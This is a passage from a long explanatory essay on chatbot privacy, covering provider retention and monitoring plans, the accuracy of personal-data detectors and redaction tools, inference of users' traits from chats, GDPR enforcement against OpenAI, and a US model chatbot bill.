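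OpenAI tried to keep the promise of zero data retention while still monitoring use. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing. The customer's messages stay on servers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated software looks for patterns across the messages. If it finds one, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share the messages with OpenAI to appeal.

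Anthropic soon announced a similar plan. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the log sits in the customer's own cloud storage, software scans a moving window of recent traffic, and warnings go to the customer's security team. Anthropic is introducing the plan in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use some of the models for their internal software with zero retention.

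The DeepLearning.AI article is sceptical of both plans. Software that scans a message has to read it, even if staff can't. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for judging activity unsafe, or explained whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. OpenAI can also withdraw its promise of zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It then keeps either encrypted logs that people may read only if the law requires it or, where it sees a severe risk, flagged messages that its staff may read.

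Both plans move the log to a different place. That suits a bank, which has its own security department and a contract it wants to keep. It would be harder for consumers. Doreen's phone could hold her recent chats for scanning, but a criminal could wipe his. A sealed server that kept a short log and released only warnings might work for both of them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption can support strong safety checks of this kind, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Appeals look especially difficult because if nobody can read the chat that led to a ban, the user can't prove it was innocent unless she kept a copy.

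A rule that covered only identifiers would avoid much of the conflict with monitoring for misuse. A monitor that looks for hacking campaigns does not need Doreen's Social Security number, so a filter could replace it with a neutral placeholder before the message is logged. If a fraudster pasted in a thousand stolen numbers, the log would still show a thousand placeholders, which is enough to raise suspicion. The conflict remains for contextual facts, because what a person says about his plans is the evidence of misuse.

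Crises are the hardest case, and privacy advocates do not ask companies to ignore them. EPIC's draft for Maryland would require companies that offer companion chatbots to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service, but would ban any other use of that inference. Companies would also have to report how many referrals they made, without any personal data. Software could do all of this during the conversation and store only a count of referrals.

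OpenAI wants chats to be private even from its own employees, with exceptions for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, which it may pass to human reviewers. Reviewers can't read a deleted chat, so a company that refers emergencies to them has to keep at least the flagged chats for a while. Those are also among the chats that people would least like strangers to see. A rule could reasonably give them the shortest deletion deadline and the strictest limits on access. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps chats flagged for breaking its rules far longer than deleted ones.

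eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises a different worry, about who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company can't see what users asked. Outside research also depends on stored chats. Researchers could use donated histories to find out how much people disclose only because OpenAI had kept the chats and users could export them. Such research could continue if users kept their own histories, but if nobody keeps a chat, it can't be used as evidence that a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

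### Courts and compulsory records

The 2025 preservation order overrode OpenAI's normal deletion but did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements. This is a good reason to require companies never to log sensitive data, rather than to delete it by a deadline, because a court can order a company to keep data it hasn't yet deleted.

OpenAI has asked lawmakers for another remedy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. Privilege could keep Doreen's letter out of a lawsuit, but it would not stop a thief from taking the letter, and it would make it easier for a company to keep everything. Where a law requires a company to keep a record, as with reports of child abuse images, the storage rule needs an exception, which can be as narrow as that law.

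### Reading a message in order to forget it

A company has to identify sensitive messages before it can leave them out of its log. The model already has to process every message to answer it, so this check doesn't require processing any additional messages. The danger is that the check can create a sensitive record of its own. If the software writes "mentions HIV" beside an account and then deletes the message, it has still stored the most sensitive information.

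The check will also make mistakes, partly because sensitivity depends on context. Identifiers are easier to find than hints about a person's health. In King's example, a person asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. A company could infer a health problem from this request, even though it contains nothing secret, and King warns that advertisements for medicines might follow. A filter that removed every such hint would also remove much ordinary conversation, while one that removed only the names of diseases would miss this request.

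Some facts are sensitive only in context, as when a request for recipes suggests an illness. For these, it seems better to apply the same rules to every chat. Companies would have to delete each chat by a short deadline unless the user chose to save it, and they could not use any chat for advertising. This would protect the person who asks for recipes without anyone having to decide whether she is ill.

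### Small firms and foreign ones

Rules can favour large firms, since only they have enough users to spread the cost of something like the hypothetical $2 million filter. Sealed servers are more demanding, and even Apple worked with Google and Nvidia to extend its own. Reason Foundation wants a single national standard so that companies do not face different duties in each state, which would matter most to firms without a legal department.

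Deleting data is much cheaper. A small company can meet a 30-day retention limit with a scheduled task, and a company that logs nothing has no database to secure. Lawmakers could require every company to delete data quickly and require expensive technology only from the largest providers. Exempting small firms would be a mistake if the exemption covered apps that pass messages to a bigger company's model, because such an app can collect as much data as a large provider and protect it less well.

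A storage rule would not stop foreign providers that ignore the law from keeping sensitive data, and only warnings can protect users from them, though only partly. This does not weaken the case for applying the rule to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### A diabetes diagnosis

A man tells a chatbot, "Remember that I have type 2 diabetes," because he wants recipes and exercise plans that suit him without having to explain his condition every time. He knows this information is sensitive, but good advice about his food and exercise depends on it.

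If the law forbade companies to store health data, a chatbot would have to refuse a user who asked it to remember his diagnosis. He would then repeat the diagnosis in every chat, and each repetition would add a small chance of interception. A rule against storing identifiers wouldn't affect him. A 30-day limit on storing any data would make the chatbot forget the diagnosis once a month.

Copilot's well-meant limit on using health information can work against users. Outside an optional feature called Copilot Health, Microsoft designs Copilot not to personalise its answers with health information. It also advises users not to share sensitive data, including health data, that they would not want the company to use. If the man ignores this advice, Copilot should not carry his diagnosis into later chats, but Microsoft keeps the conversation for 18 months unless he deletes it. He would bear most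 of the risk of storage and get little of the benefit. Copilot Health suits him better because it is meant to use what he tells it about his health, and he can inspect and delete the profile.

ChatGPT would probably save the fact, because OpenAI trains it to save sensitive information only when a user asks, and he has asked. But he only asked the chatbot to use the diagnosis when it answers him. He hasn't agreed to let anyone train a model on it, sell advertising with it or keep it after he changes his mind. A rule could let companies store sensitive facts only at the user's request and only for the purpose the user gave. This would let ChatGPT remember his diagnosis but forbid the rest. Because ChatGPT usually saves facts without being asked, the rule would also end most memories of this kind, including some that users would miss.

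The company could make even this memory safer. His phone could store the sentence and send it with each question to a sealed server, which would delete it after answering. If the company stores the sentence instead, deleting it has to remove every copy, including the one in the chat where he asked for the memory.

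## Detecting and removing identifiers on the device or the server

Both a tool that warns Doreen before she sends the letter and a provider that promises to keep only filtered chats must first find her Social Security number. *Redaction* means removing or replacing identifiers in a text before anyone sends or stores it. Doreen could do this by covering one line with a strip of paper, but it is harder for software, which has to distinguish her Social Security number from the case number, phone number and sums of money that the letter probably also contains.

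### How a detector works

The simplest detectors search for patterns. A Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, and most payment card numbers have 16. Pattern searches are fast and run on any device, but they also catch order numbers, parcel codes and anything else with the right number of digits.

Card numbers include a safeguard against such accidents. The last digit is a *check digit*, which the issuer chooses so that the whole number passes an arithmetic test. Working from the right, software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

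Programmers often test payment software with the dummy card number 4111 1111 1111 1111. The check doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, which gives 8 and seven 2s, or 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and bring the sum to 30, so the number passes. If a typing error turned the last digit into a 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail.

The check-digit test for card numbers rejects about 90% of random 16-digit numbers. Social Security numbers have no check digit. The US government never issues ones that start with 9, 000 or 666, or that have 00 in the middle group or 0000 at the end, but these rules still allow about 89% of all nine-digit numbers. An unrelated nine-digit string, such as a long ZIP code without its hyphen, is therefore almost nine times as likely to pass for a Social Security number as an unrelated 16-digit string is to pass for a card number.

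For this reason, many detectors also check the words around a number. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector for personally identifiable information (PII) that they built at the technology company Cisco. Under their rules, "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" does not contain a card number, even though the digits pass the test. "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" does contain one, even though its digits add up to 64 and fail. Flagging the failed number makes sense, because a user who mistypes one digit has still revealed nearly the whole card number. Only one replacement digit in each of the 16 positions makes the number pass, so a thief would have 16 numbers to try.

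Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes *named-entity recognition*, which uses software trained on labelled examples to mark the people, places and organisations in a text. Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft developed, combines this with pattern searches. It can recognise "Jordan" as a person's name but can't reliably determine whether Jordan is the user's colleague or a famous basketball player.

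A detector built on a language model can use more of the context. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. The company took a model that predicts the next word and retrained it to label each piece of a text (OpenAI, 2026). The labels cover eight categories, including private people's names, addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords, and mark where each item begins and ends. The software then picks the most probable sequence of labels that fits together, so that a phone number is marked as one item.

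OpenAI used simple invented examples to test how much the filter depends on surrounding words. The filter found 86% of the personal details when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came first, 71% when the clue came afterwards, and 58% when there was no clue. For phone numbers, it found 92% with a clue in front and 32% with none.

The filter can also remove too much. In a business email that OpenAI used to illustrate the release, the filter masked a product launch date and a project file number, although neither identifies a private person. Anyone who asked a chatbot to put that launch in a calendar would have had to type the date again.

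### How accurate detectors are

A detector can miss identifiers or flag harmless text. *Recall* is the share of identifiers it finds, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. If a text contains 10 identifiers and a detector flags 12 items, 9 of them correctly, its recall is 9/10, or 0.90, and its precision is 9/12, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.82 here. A perfect detector scores 1. The formula treats both kinds of error equally, although a missed Social Security number usually does more harm than a false alarm.

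OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for its filter on a large collection of invented texts in several languages, or 0.97 after correcting mistakes in the collection's labels. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently tested the filter alongside other detectors on 32 sets of text. The figures below are F1 scores on two of those sets, both invented and in English.

| Detector | General text | Medical questions |
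|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, asked to list personal data | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Presidio | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Uppala's 0.86 is lower than OpenAI's 0.96 partly because he counted an item as found only if its beginning and end were exactly right, while OpenAI scored each piece of text separately for its main figure. On medical text, the filter found 82% of the labelled items, but only 32% of its flags were correct. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, also found that only about a quarter of the filter's flags in legal and medical text were correct.

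The medical score somewhat understates the filter's accuracy. The people who built that set labelled only the questioner's own details, so a detector lost points for removing the doctor's name. OpenAI reported that retraining the filter on a tenth of the set's training examples raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96. The filter could evidently find most of the items once it was trained on the labellers' definition. A hospital can retrain a filter this way, but a chatbot provider receives medical questions, contracts and computer code, and has to choose one definition for everyone.

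In OpenAI's test with a clue in front, the filter found 96% of personal details in English, but 79% in Hindi and 76% in both Portuguese and Urdu. Many of the Rutgers donors speak Hindi, Portuguese or Urdu, so a filter like this would protect them less well than it would protect Doreen.

Hsu and Berlin compared detectors under stricter conditions. They set each detector to raise false alarms for any given type of identifier in no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real WildChat conversations, then measured how many identifiers it found in two collections of invented text. Their own model found 98% of the card numbers in one collection and nearly all in the other. It found 92% and 99% of the Social Security numbers. A larger model from NVIDIA found only 49% of the Social Security numbers in the harder collection.

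These figures depend heavily on who labels the test. Under the harder collection's original labels, the Cisco model found only 24% of the Social Security numbers. The original labellers had often marked strings as identifiers when nothing in the sentence showed what they were, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Two AI models that judged a sample of the disputed cases agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so the relabelling looks like an improvement but not a clear-cut one. The new labels also favour the Cisco model, because the same AI system labelled both its training examples and the test.

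When identifiers are rare, even a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can be wrong in more than half of its warnings. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a Social Security number. In 100,000 conversations, a detector with 92% recall would find 92 of the 100 real numbers and could raise about 100 false alarms.

Detectors also confuse one identifier with another, which matters if a company blocks tax numbers but only counts phone numbers. One of the rival models in the Cisco comparison labelled a French driving licence number as an internet address. People can also accidentally hide a number from the software. OpenAI's filter found 67% of items with digits spelled out as words and 63% of items with unusual spacing.

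All these tests used text, but Doreen uploaded a picture. Other software would first have to convert it into text, and a fold in the paper could cause the detector to miss a digit that a person could easily read.

### Where the detector can sit

A detector can run on the user's own device, in the provider's web page or app, or on the provider's server before it logs the message. An employer can also put one between its staff and outside chatbots.

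| Place | Who controls it | Who pays | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser extension or app that the user installs | The user | The user, in effort and computing power | The redacted text |
| The provider's web page or app, before sending | The provider | Mostly the provider | The redacted text, if the user accepts the changes |
| The provider's server, before logging | The provider | The provider | The whole message, but only the redacted text goes into the log |

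Software on the user's device works with any chatbot and needs no promise from the provider. But it protects only people who care enough to install it, and they need a powerful enough device and have to trust whoever wrote the software. One version of *Rescriber*, an experimental extension for ChatGPT, runs on an Apple computer with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. On one such machine, it took an average of 3.4 seconds to check a message. Another version took 1.4 seconds but sent the message to GPT-4o, so OpenAI received the details the user was trying to keep from it. The choice between speed and privacy may be getting easier, because OpenAI's filter is small enough to run in a web browser.

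A detector in the provider's page would reach every user of that page without installation. Outsiders could check that it works by recording what the browser sends, as Jazlan and colleagues did to find the trackers. But the provider can change its page at any time, and it has little reason to interrupt people who are about to give it data.

A filter on the server is hard for outsiders to check, and like a deletion deadline, it does not stop an intruder who reads messages as they arrive. But it lets the chatbot use a detail in its answer without the company keeping it, and it covers people who use the mobile app or ignore every warning. The computing seems cheap. Hsu and Berlin's model handled about 60 messages a second on a single specialised processor, or roughly five million a day. They suggest using a small model like this to check all traffic and sending only the suspicious messages to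 a slower, more careful one. If their speeds hold up in practice, most of the hypothetical filter's $2 million cost would have to come from things like staff, testing and complaints rather than processors.

OpenAI lists cleaning text before storage as one of the intended uses of its filter. It uses a retrained version in its own "privacy-preserving workflows" but does not specify which ones. It also warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

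How sensitive a detector should be depends on whether it filters logs on the server or warns the user on the device. A server filter that wrongly masks a parcel code in the log causes little trouble unless the user returns to that chat. A warning about the same code interrupts the user, who may stop reading warnings after several false alarms. A sensible designer would therefore let the server filter redact too much and make the warning more selective, though the warning would then miss more identifiers.

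*PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that language models detect personal data adequately but struggle to tell which items matter to the user's question, especially when a text concerns several people. If a filter masked every address, a chatbot couldn't give directions to one, which is a good argument for asking the user which details to keep.

### Warnings at the moment of sending

A *just-in-time notice* is a warning that appears when a user is about to send sensitive data. It avoids the main weakness of official lists, that people have to remember them while busy with something else.

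The extension in *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) highlights personal details, including health and financial ones, when the user stops typing. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder such as NAME1 or have the tool generalize it, so that a street address in New York becomes "near Central Park". If ChatGPT's answer contains a placeholder, the extension puts the real name back on the user's screen.

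Zhou and colleagues tested both versions with 12 Americans, who each used them on a prompt of their own and on one of three prepared tasks: answering an email, analysing a table of travel data, or writing a thank-you letter to a therapist. Participants were satisfied with the answer to the redacted prompt in 49 of 58 attempts (84%). In those 49 attempts, they removed or generalised an average of 30 details from the travel table but only 1.3 from their own prompts. The lower figure may be closer to ordinary use, though many participants had avoided bringing their most private prompts to a recorded session.

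Redaction usually did little harm to the answers. GPT-4o rated most answers to redacted prompts about equal to answers to the originals. The exception was the travel table, where the many placeholders made the analysis worse. One participant who removed health details expected a much vaguer answer but got nearly the same one.

The most worrying result is that participants rated the two versions of the tool about equally for protecting privacy, although they removed an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and only 4.1 with the version that can run on a user's own computer. In a separate accuracy test, the GPT-4o version found 88% of personal details and the other found 63%. Participants could judge the details the tool highlighted, but they had no list of the ones it missed. A weak detector can therefore make people feel safer than they are, and some may then type things they would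 otherwise have held back.

The interviews also suggest why people leave highlighted details in. Some thought the chatbot needed them, especially for medical questions. Others believed that changing one detail, such as their height or weight, protected them enough. One participant rejected a suggestion because the tool had turned "downtown Troy" into "State Park", which changed the meaning. Another complained that checking messages interrupted their routine of typing, pressing enter and typing again. Better detection would not address most of these reasons.

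Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tried a notice panel with ten computer science students. The panel lists the identifiers it has found and offers to remove each one, replace it with a fake, or make it more general, for instance by reducing a date of birth to a year. Users can apply a change to one item or to all items of the same type. The panel also has answers to common questions and buttons for opting out of training, switching off memory, and sending the message anyway.

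The students had one hour-long session without the panel and one with it, one to four days apart. The researchers varied which of the two sets of tasks students did in each session so that easier material would not distort the comparison. When the panel made the students more careful, they sometimes went beyond its suggestions and edited the text themselves.

The researchers had planted the identifiers and built the panel's detector to find every one of them, an advantage that no real product has. The study thus shows how people react to a detector that never misses an item on its list, but not how they would react after repeated false alarms. In the companion study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, a survey at least a week after the sessions repeated questions that the students had answered beforehand. The survey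 can show what they remembered, but not what they typed into ChatGPT that week.

Seven of the ten students felt that the panel had affected them. Even in a random sample of ten chatbot users, that result would fit a true share anywhere between 35% and 93%, and these students were volunteers from one university. Zhou and colleagues recruited only people who already worried about privacy, and 11 of the 12 participants said they had previously tried to share less with ChatGPT. Neither study covers people who don't care about privacy, or those who care but are in a hurry.

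Small studies also can't detect the modest effects that are most likely in real life. For example, the hospital's phishing training cut the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that small with a single test email would take roughly 6,000 people in each group.

In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran a larger experiment on a related tool. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which many regard as cheating. One group could not change its answers afterwards, another could edit them without help, and a third could edit them with software that highlighted personal details and suggested replacements. The suggestions significantly reduced the personal data in the final transcripts without making the answers less relevant or clear. People who edited without help sometimes added new personal details.

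This is better evidence that pointing to particular details works, but people edited after the interview, when the chatbot had already received everything they said. They may also have more patience for editing after a conversation than while waiting for an answer. As with Rescriber, people's impressions were a poor guide, because all three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy.

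### What redaction leaves behind

Even if a detector worked perfectly and every user accepted its suggestions, the remaining text would still contain jobs, hobbies, worries and turns of phrase that a language model can use to guess who is writing.

Zaman and Garimella tested this on the histories of 1,057 of the Rutgers donors. They used Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which users described themselves, as in "I am a single mom of two", and then asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table compares its F1 scores, averaged across groups in proportion to their size, with those of two simpler methods.

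| Trait | Always guess the largest group | Older machine-learning method | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The comparison columns are needed to interpret the F1 scores. About two-thirds of the donors were men, so a program that always answered "man" would score 0.52 for gender. Llama's 0.76 is a real improvement, but its 0.51 for age is barely better than the older method's score. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of the donor's history, or about 21 messages for a donor with 427.

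The country result is less striking than it looks, because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, which identifies them in a sample with only three other countries. Zaman and Garimella are also inconsistent about place names. They describe removing them in one passage, but their detailed account says they did not use name-recognition software to decide which messages to drop. If cities and currencies stayed in, guessing the country was fairly easy. The gender result does not depend on these clues.

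The model also made large errors that the averages don't show. It correctly identified only half of the 360 women, compared with 89% of the men, and read 165 of the women as men. It did not identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It misread about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis, often as American or British.

Llama gave short reasons for its guesses, and Zaman and Garimella found the same stereotypes in many of them. The model took questions about programming or finance as signs of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in new technology as a sign of youth. The researchers also required Llama to choose "male" or "female" every time. An advertiser could instead use only the confident guesses, which would probably be right more often.

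Other online histories can also reveal personal details. The study included Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian donors. ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses about education, age and voting, while searches gave better guesses than ChatGPT histories about gender, religion and income.

Redaction is therefore good protection against identity theft. If Doreen's log contains a placeholder where her Social Security number was, a thief who copies the log can't use it to take out a loan. Redaction also makes it harder for a stranger to connect a leaked chat to a named person, although the remaining details may sometimes be enough. It does much less against *profiling*, building a picture of someone's traits and circumstances from their data. The log would still show that its owner has a tax dispute and is frightened about it, and the provider would still know whose account it was.

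Removing identifiers offers limited protection, whether users or companies do it. A user who covers every identifier still reveals a great deal through what she asks, and a company that filters identifiers out of its logs can still sell advertising based on the rest. Models can also infer false information about users. If a model infers that a woman is a man because she asks about Linux, neither she nor a filter can remove the error from her messages, because she never typed it.

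## What existing and proposed laws say about who is responsible

The GDPR treats a guess about a named person as personal data and gives people the right to correct personal data that is wrong. This right covers a woman whose chatbot provider's records describe her as a man. European lawmakers decided who is responsible for such data before chatbots became popular, and the main doubt is whether anyone enforces the rules. U.S. states are still deciding who is responsible, and most of the chatbot laws they have passed deal with other dangers.

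### Duties under the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer chatbot, this is normally the provider. People who process data for their own household affairs have no duties under the GDPR. If Doreen lived in Dublin and uploaded a letter from the Irish tax office, European law would not require her to cover her tax number. A school, however, has to answer for what its staff do with student records, such as a teacher typing a student's mark into a chatbot.

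Under Article 5's rule of *data minimisation*, a controller may process only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its stated purposes. Article 5 also requires the controller to stop keeping data in a form that identifies people once that is no longer necessary for those purposes.

How much minimisation restricts a provider depends on the purposes the provider names. Explaining Doreen's letter doesn't require her tax number, and that purpose ends once the chatbot has answered. But the provider can also name other purposes, such as safety and training, or letting her reread her old chats until she deletes them. Minimisation can therefore allow storage, but the provider must justify each use and, under Article 5, prove that it complies.

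Article 25 requires *data protection by design and by default*. Controllers have to build safeguards into their products and choose default settings that process only the data each purpose needs, which limits both how much they collect and how long they keep it. They may take account of cost and the state of technology, so the duty can grow as tools improve. In 2022 a provider could have argued that no cheap software could reliably find identifiers in chats. That argument is harder to make now that OpenAI has released its own filter, although a regulator would have to consider how often such filters fail.

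Article 9 of the GDPR has stricter rules for special-category data, which includes health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexuality. Companies may not process this data unless an exception applies, and the obvious one for a chatbot is the user's explicit consent. The categories leave out some data that most people consider sensitive, such as tax numbers, card numbers and passwords. Consent is also awkward in a chat, because the provider receives a diagnosis before it can ask about it. It could ask when the user opens an account, but a user can't consent on behalf of a former partner whose HIV status she mentions.

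People can claim compensation when a controller breaks these rules. They have to prove the damage and that the violation caused it, so tracing a fraudulent loan to a chatbot would be as hard in Dublin as in Ohio. But in 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage, and that the controller has to prove its security was adequate. In Dublin, Doreen might be able to sue over the leak without waiting for a fraudulent loan.

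### The ChatGPT taskforce

The GDPR does not directly address whether a provider can tell users not to type in personal data and then hold them responsible when they do. This question came up after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and other national regulators opened investigations. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so no single regulator took the lead, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce published its interim results in the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

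The EU taskforce on ChatGPT relied on the GDPR's principle of fairness, which bars companies from processing data in ways that are unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. It concluded that a data controller should not transfer the risks of its business to the people whose data it holds. A company that offers ChatGPT to the public should assume that "individuals will sooner or later input personal data", according to the taskforce's report, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. If that data becomes part of the model and reaches other users, OpenAI remains responsible and should not argue that it had prohibited the input. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, reads this as essentially prohibiting terms that make users responsible for what they type.

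5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European 'ChatGPT Taskforce'* (2024), a bulletin by London barristers, likewise describes a general bar on "risk transfer" to users. The taskforce's own example covers only data that a model learns in training and repeats to other people. Those passages do not require OpenAI to stop storing chats or to filter identifiers out of them. But the reasoning seems to apply to stored chats too, because a company that must expect people to type in personal data must also expect its logs to contain it.

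The taskforce also wanted OpenAI to inform users "clearly and demonstrably" that it might train on what they typed, even though they could opt out. By this reasoning, Google's request that users not enter confidential information helps to inform them but would not be a defence.

The taskforce's report has limited legal weight. The EDPB described it as preliminary views that did not prejudge any national investigation, and William Fry notes that it is not formal guidance. In February 2025 the board extended the taskforce's work to AI enforcement in general, according to National Law Review.

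### Italy's fine and the reform of the GDPR

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists further alleged violations, including failure to report a March 2023 data breach, shortcomings in the privacy policy and a lack of age checks.

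The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online to explain how companies train AI models. The order was an unusual attempt to combine the two approaches, because it would have made the provider pay to educate users.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision, including the fine and the campaign, as Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) reports. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court ruled only on the first, which PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* describes as a procedural point that affects how regulators handle cases across borders. The court therefore did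 not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training, or test the taskforce's view that companies can't shift responsibility to users.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission will probably lead future cases against OpenAI. It became the lead authority for cross-border complaints against OpenAI when the company set up an Irish company in February 2024.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would confirm that companies can rely on their *legitimate interests* to develop and operate AI, which means they need no consent if their need for the data outweighs the effect on people. It would also allow some special-category data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to keep it out. In June 2026 the EDPB (2026) was still waiting for "more clarity on this proposal". Lawmakers reached political agreement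 in spring 2026 on a separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

### A model bill for American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't normally protect a blood test result that a patient types into ChatGPT herself. California's general privacy act forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose, which is close to the GDPR's rule.

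Three advocacy groups want states to pass something more specific. In *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), Winters, Williams and Bouffard, who work for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's group Fairplay, offer legislators a text to copy. Its main data rules are these:

- Providers may not use chat logs to decide whether to show a user an advertisement, which one to show, or how to present it.
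- Providers may not sell chat logs.
- Providers need an adult's opt-in consent to train on chats, and may not train on the chats of anyone they know or should know to be under 18.
- Providers must run a security programme in proportion to the data they hold, and publish it.
- Providers may not keep chat logs for longer than five years, unless the law requires it.

The bill's definitions make some of these rules stricter than they look. A "chat log" includes any message the user sends, even if the company never stores it. A provider could therefore show everyone the same ad, but couldn't use someone's request for low-sugar recipes to choose an ad for sugar substitutes. A "provider" is anyone who creates, distributes or makes a chatbot available, so the bill would cover wrapper apps such as Chat & Ask AI as well as the companies whose models they use.

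Consent has to be a separate, clear act. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and refusing must take no more steps than agreeing. All six companies in the Stanford study appeared to train on chats by default, and this rule would end that default for adults. A company also couldn't charge more or provide a worse service to people who refuse.

Other definitions leave gaps. A company does not "sell" data by passing it to a firm that processes it on the company's behalf, so Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn might be able to keep sending prompts to a session-replay service if their contracts described the service that way. The effect on chatbot memory is also unclear. Providers would need an express request and consent before using personal data "other than input data" to shape answers. A memory entry that ChatGPT writes about a user is arguably the company's inference, not the user's input.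 If a court agreed, the rule would cover the roughly 96% of entries that ChatGPT made without a detectable request.

One clause of the bill could work against privacy. It bars companies from implying that a chatbot's output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, including "any representation that a user's input data or chat log is confidential". The drafters presumably want to stop people from believing that a chatbot has a therapist's duty of confidentiality. But read literally, the clause might also stop Meta from truthfully advertising a chat mode that even Meta can't read.

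### What the limit on storage would change

Even this bill allows companies to store conversations for years. Winters and colleagues set the limit at ten years in their January version. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a five-year limit would not require it to delete any conversation before the end of November 2027. A thief who copied five years of a steady user's logs would get about 61 times as many messages as from a provider that deletes them after 30 days.

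The bill puts more weight on making companies pay. It does not require them to filter out identifiers, and it sets no shorter deadline for health data.

The liability section makes a provider strictly liable for any injury it causes a user through the use of its chatbot, meaning it is liable even if it took all reasonable care. A company that may keep chats for five years therefore has a reason to delete them sooner, because it has to pay for the harm they cause.

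That pressure may be weak in cases of identity theft. Suppose Ohio had adopted the bill before Doreen uploaded her letter, and a year later an intruder copied the letter from a provider that had followed all the data rules. Doreen would not have to prove that the provider was careless, but she would still have to prove that the thief got her number from the chatbot. She might also have to persuade a court that a stranger's loan application is the kind of injury the section covers, since the harms the bill names are suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, dependence and the like.

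She would have a much easier case if the provider had trained on her letter without asking or kept it for six years. She could then claim $5,000 for the violation itself, or her actual loss if greater, without tracing the loan. The company's records would show what it had kept and for how long.

A fixed sum can also be far too high. In the invented service with a million users, each identifier that someone typed in had a one in 100 chance of leading to a $5,000 fraud, so the expected harm was $50. An award of $5,000 is 100 times that. It would encourage roughly the right amount of care if about one affected user in 100 sued, but far too much if lawyers sued on behalf of everyone. Codeway exposed the messages of 25 million people. If only 100,000 of them lived in one state and each had one valid claim for $5,000, Codeway would owe $500 million. However, the $50 estimate leaves out shame and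 distress, which may be the larger harm for people who asked about suicide.

The bill also leaves existing defences in place. In many American states, defendants can reduce an award by showing that the plaintiff was partly at fault. A provider might still argue that Doreen should have covered her number, although states differ on whether this defence works against strict liability claims.

### New Jersey's A5607

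New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is the most visible bill based on the groups' model bill, a connection EPIC confirms. Its profiling rule and monthly risk assessments match the January version, but it allows data to be stored for a much shorter time.

| | Model bill, January 2026 | Model bill, June 2026 | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
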